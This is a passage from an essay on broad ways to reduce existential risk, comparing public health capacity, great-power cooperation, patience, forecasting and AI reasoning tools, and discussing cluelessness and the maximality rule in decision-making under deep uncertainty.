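Laboratory research meant to protect public health can also endanger it. In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of the disease. She almost certainly caught it from a research laboratory in the building where she worked. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, gives research on enhanced pathogens as an example of protective work that could cause an outbreak or help somebody make a weapon. These risks are a serious objection to a few kinds of laboratory work, but a weak one to contact tracing,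 hospital ventilation and stocks of protective equipment.

### Peace and cooperation between great powers

Better relations between powerful states mainly change the choices they make. Carl Shulman argued this in an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft, objecting that assuming a single planner for the whole world removes nearly all of the problem. Such a planner would never use nuclear weapons in war, so it would have no arsenals, and it would have spent enough after earlier coronavirus outbreaks to stop Covid-19 at the start. Real governments build dangerous technologies because they fear being conquered by a rival, and they will keep doing so however rich they become.

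If Shulman is right, cooperation matters far more than wealth, as it does in the version of the simulation where governments mostly ignore how their safety measures benefit foreigners.

The best evidence comes from the end of the Cold War. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and let each other's inspectors watch. It is hard to tell how much the treaty reduced danger by itself, because relations were improving anyway. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating, so at least some of the protection depended on continued goodwill.

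Friederich points out that cutting arsenals can make war more likely. If a surprise attack would destroy 95 percent of a country's missiles, a country with 1,000 would have 50 left to strike back with, but a country with 100 would have five, which an attacker might hope to stop. This is a good reason to keep the remaining weapons hard to destroy, for example on submarines. Friederich's point is an argument against badly designed cuts more than against cooperation in general.

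A treaty can also restrain only the honest side, as the Soviet biological weapons programme shows.

### Whether patience calms conflicts or sharpens them

In the planner's simulation, greater concern for the future lowers the long-run hazard rate more than greater wealth does. Shulman doubts that this carries over to a world of rivals, because people who care more about the future have more reason to try to control it as well as to avoid a catastrophe. Someone who cares about the next thousand years may care a great deal about which religion or political system prevails. He notes that while only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists recommended attacking the Soviet Union first, partly because they feared that totalitarian rule would last.

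An invented example shows when patience helps. Suppose that racing to build a dangerous technology gives a country an extra 30 percent chance of shaping the long-run future, and adds a 5 percent chance of destroying it. The country's leaders value that future at $F$, and a share $w$ of its value depends on their own side being in charge. Racing also costs one unit now. Their gain from racing is

$$0.3\,wF-0.05\,F-1$$

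| Value placed on the future | Gain from racing if $w$ is 10% | Gain from racing if $w$ is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $F=5$ | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| $F=100$ | −3 | +9 |

Impatient leaders don't race in either case, because the immediate losses outweigh everything else. Patient leaders hold back even more firmly if they think the future would be nearly as good under their rivals, but they race if they think half its value depends on winning. At $F=100$, they switch between holding back and racing when $w$ is 20 percent.

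Trammell replied that patience has roughly symmetric effects on arms races, but he thought races were a smaller part of the problem than governments' neglect of most of the benefits of safety to other countries and later generations. He guessed that the United States would pay perhaps ten times as much to reduce existential risk if it cared about foreigners as much as its own citizens. It would pay many orders of magnitude more if it stopped discounting the future, even if it cared only about what happened inside its borders. He was somewhat more worried about runaway climate change than about nuclear war, and somewhat more worried about ordinary carelessness for profit in AI and biotechnology than about arms races. He said he held this ranking loosely.

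Shulman replied that concern for people alive today is reason enough to guard against extinction. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a sensible world government would spend enormous sums and delay a technology to avoid that. He thinks governments fail to do so because they compete and reason badly, so making them more patient would not solve the main problem.

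Shulman is more convincing on nuclear weapons and on any technology that gives its owner power over others. Trammell's point is stronger for slow dangers that nobody gains by causing, such as climate change. There may also be less room for improvement than the models suggest. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) cites a 2003 study by Shane Frederick as evidence that the public doesn't value future lives less simply because they come later. If that is right, the impatience lies mostly in elections, budgets and company accounts. Wales has tried to change this with a 2015 law that requires public bodies to consider future generations, and a commissioner who can advise but not overrule them. The commissioner opposed a new motorway that the Welsh government dropped in 2019, though ministers also cited its cost. Nobody has tested a law like this on an existential risk.

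### Better reasoning, with and without machines

Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers predicted world events. The team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers found that only about an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by roughly 10 percent over a year. But most of the questions were about events only months away, and a government has to believe a forecast before it will act on it.

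Better forecasting can backfire by helping an institution with harmful aims, as any gain in competence can. Less obviously, good public reasoning about danger draws attention to the thing it warns about. Friederich notes that malicious people might learn of a way to cause harm from a warning. Well-meaning people can respond badly too. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about very capable AI, had interested many people in building it and had played a critical part in the decision to found the company.

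AI tools might improve reasoning and negotiation much faster than training people one at a time. In a 2024 study, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, had small groups of British people write down their views on divisive questions, and an AI system drafted a statement that each whole group might accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. But the participants had nothing to lose by agreeing, unlike governments negotiating over weapons. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported the same year that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

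An AI system that can talk people out of false beliefs can presumably also persuade them of false ones. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 British adults in 2025 and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Sales of these tools also help pay for more capable models. Both are strong reasons to doubt that the tools protect more than they endanger, and no experiment has yet shown that the benefit to high-stakes decisions outweighs these risks.

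### The candidates compared

In the table, high confidence means at least about an 80 percent chance that the measure lowers total existential risk, moderate means about 65 percent, and low means about 55 percent. These are judgements based on the evidence above, and they concern only the direction of the effect, not its size.

| Measure | Frontier or spread | Ability or choice | When protection arrives | Who gains | Confidence |
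|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health capacity, without research that enhances pathogens | Spread | Ability to protect | Within years | Everyone exposed to outbreaks | High |
| Peace and cooperation between great powers | Mostly neither | Choice | As soon as relations improve | The states with the most dangerous weapons | High |
| Forecasting and public reasoning | Mostly neither | Choice | Years, if leaders listen | Whoever adopts it | Moderate |
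| Patience and concern for future people | Neither | Choice | Probably decades | Voters and leaders | Moderate with cooperation, low without |
| AI tools for reasoning and negotiation | Spread, but sales fund the frontier | Choice | Possibly within years | Buyers, including armies | Low |
| Catch-up growth in poor countries | Spread at first | Ability | Decades | Poor people and their governments | Low |

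These improvements differ as much in the size of their effects as in how confident we can be about them. Peace between great powers could matter enormously, but a donor would find it very hard to bring about. Donors can easily fund clinics, though each one has little effect.

Confidence also falls as the chain of causes gets longer. According to EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an intervention can be broad because its effects pass through many steps or because they follow many different paths. A contact tracer can stop an outbreak in one or two steps, while greater patience has to affect voters, leaders, budgets and rivals before it makes a weapon less likely. If a chain has five steps and each independently works as intended 90 percent of the time, the whole chain works about 59 percent of the time.

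### The objection that nobody can estimate these effects

A sceptic can say that 55 and 80 percent are equally made up. The philosophical version of this complaint starts from the endless consequences of every action. Greaves's *Cluelessness* gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. Helping her delays other travellers by a few seconds, which changes which children people conceive, and so everything those children do. These effects don't cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the net result is typically around 100 times the size of one effect.

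Greaves thinks this kind of ignorance, which she calls simple cluelessness, is harmless. Before acting, nobody has more reason to expect a dictator to result from helping the old lady than from walking past her, so the unknown effects don't change the expected value of either choice. In complex cluelessness, there are different kinds of reasons to expect each option to turn out better, and nobody knows how to weigh them.

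Her main example is giving out bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives may raise the population, or may lower it if parents then choose to have fewer children. A larger population may strain the environment, or may produce more inventors. Mogensen adds that any of these changes would presumably alter the risk of human extinction slightly, and that even a slight change could matter greatly. He cites Bostrom's estimate that lowering extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Toby Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* explains why effects on extinction, unlike most effects, don't fade. A catastrophe could happen in our own time, it would be permanent, and people could prevent it.

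Someone this uncertain may not have a single probability for each outcome, so Mogensen represents their beliefs with a set of probability functions that each fit the evidence. Under the *maximality rule*, a person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value according to every function in the set. Mogensen argues that a perfectly impartial donor who follows this rule need not prefer bed nets to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, even though saving a child's life with bed nets costs about \$4,500 and the foundation spends about \$7,500 to give a sick child a special day.

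The rule also gives no preference between the measure in the earlier example and doing nothing if someone thinks the effectiveness of protection could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.2. The measure raises the hazard rate by 1.8 percent at the lower end of that range and lowers it by 4.3 percent at the upper end.

Mogensen can't dismiss the rule, but he doesn't claim that it is correct. He also admits that he can't prove a reasonable person's probabilities must be so spread out, and relies on intuition instead. He is inclined to believe the usual conclusions about which charities are best. He expects the objection to apply not just to broad measures but also to work aimed directly at preventing extinction, where evidence of success is just as scarce.

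Friederich argues that if bed nets had systematic side effects, they would show up repeatedly in similar places, so researchers could look for them one at a time. GiveWell did this for four possible harms, including insecticide resistance and damage to local markets for nets, and concluded that none was likely to outweigh the benefits. Harms that depend on a long string of coincidences fall under simple cluelessness. Checking for harms one at a time works well for local side effects but much less well for extinction, which nobody can observe repeatedly. Friederich also thinks that attempts to shape the distant future are unusually likely to go wrong.

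### Rankings that survive

Even under the maximality rule, some comparisons have a clear answer. If two versions of the earlier measure both raise protection by 8 percent, but the first raises danger by 5 percent and the second by 3, the second is better however effective protection is, because that uncertainty affects both equally. At an effectiveness of 0.3, both raise risk, the first by 2.6 percent and the second by 0.6 percent. We can therefore be sure that the second is better than the first without knowing whether it is better than doing nothing.

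Many practical choices can reduce danger while keeping the same benefit. Good containment makes a disease laboratory less likely to leak without reducing the protection its work gives people. A team that finds a way past DNA screening can publish the fix and restrict the sensitive details. Arms cuts that leave each side's remaining missiles on submarines are safer than cuts of the same size that leave them exposed in silos.

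Comparisons with doing nothing are harder. Public health capacity and great-power peace come closest to passing, but a determined sceptic can still argue against either. For example, healthier countries grow, and some of them may one day build dangerous technology. Public health capacity ranks above doing nothing only for people who think this risk matters less than stopping outbreaks. That view seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about probabilities that doesn't follow from the rule.

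Doing nothing also has a weakness, which follows from Mogensen's point about bed nets. If the nets do harm because they add to an excessive population, then paying for family planning would presumably do more good than granting a wish. Similarly, a donor who believes broad growth is harmful because it hastens dangerous AI should fund AI safety work, and a donor who believes growth is beneficial should fund growth. Keeping the money is not the best choice on either view. The maximality rule still permits it because no single alternative beats it on both views, but a stricter rule that permits only options that are best on at least one view would forbid it.

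The number of such opportunities is disputed. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, distinguish the claim that there are a few good ways to improve the far future from the claim that there are many, enough to decide nearly every choice people make. They reach no firm conclusion. If only a few exist, most broad improvements have to be justified by their benefits to people in the next few decades, and catch-up growth is easy to justify that way.
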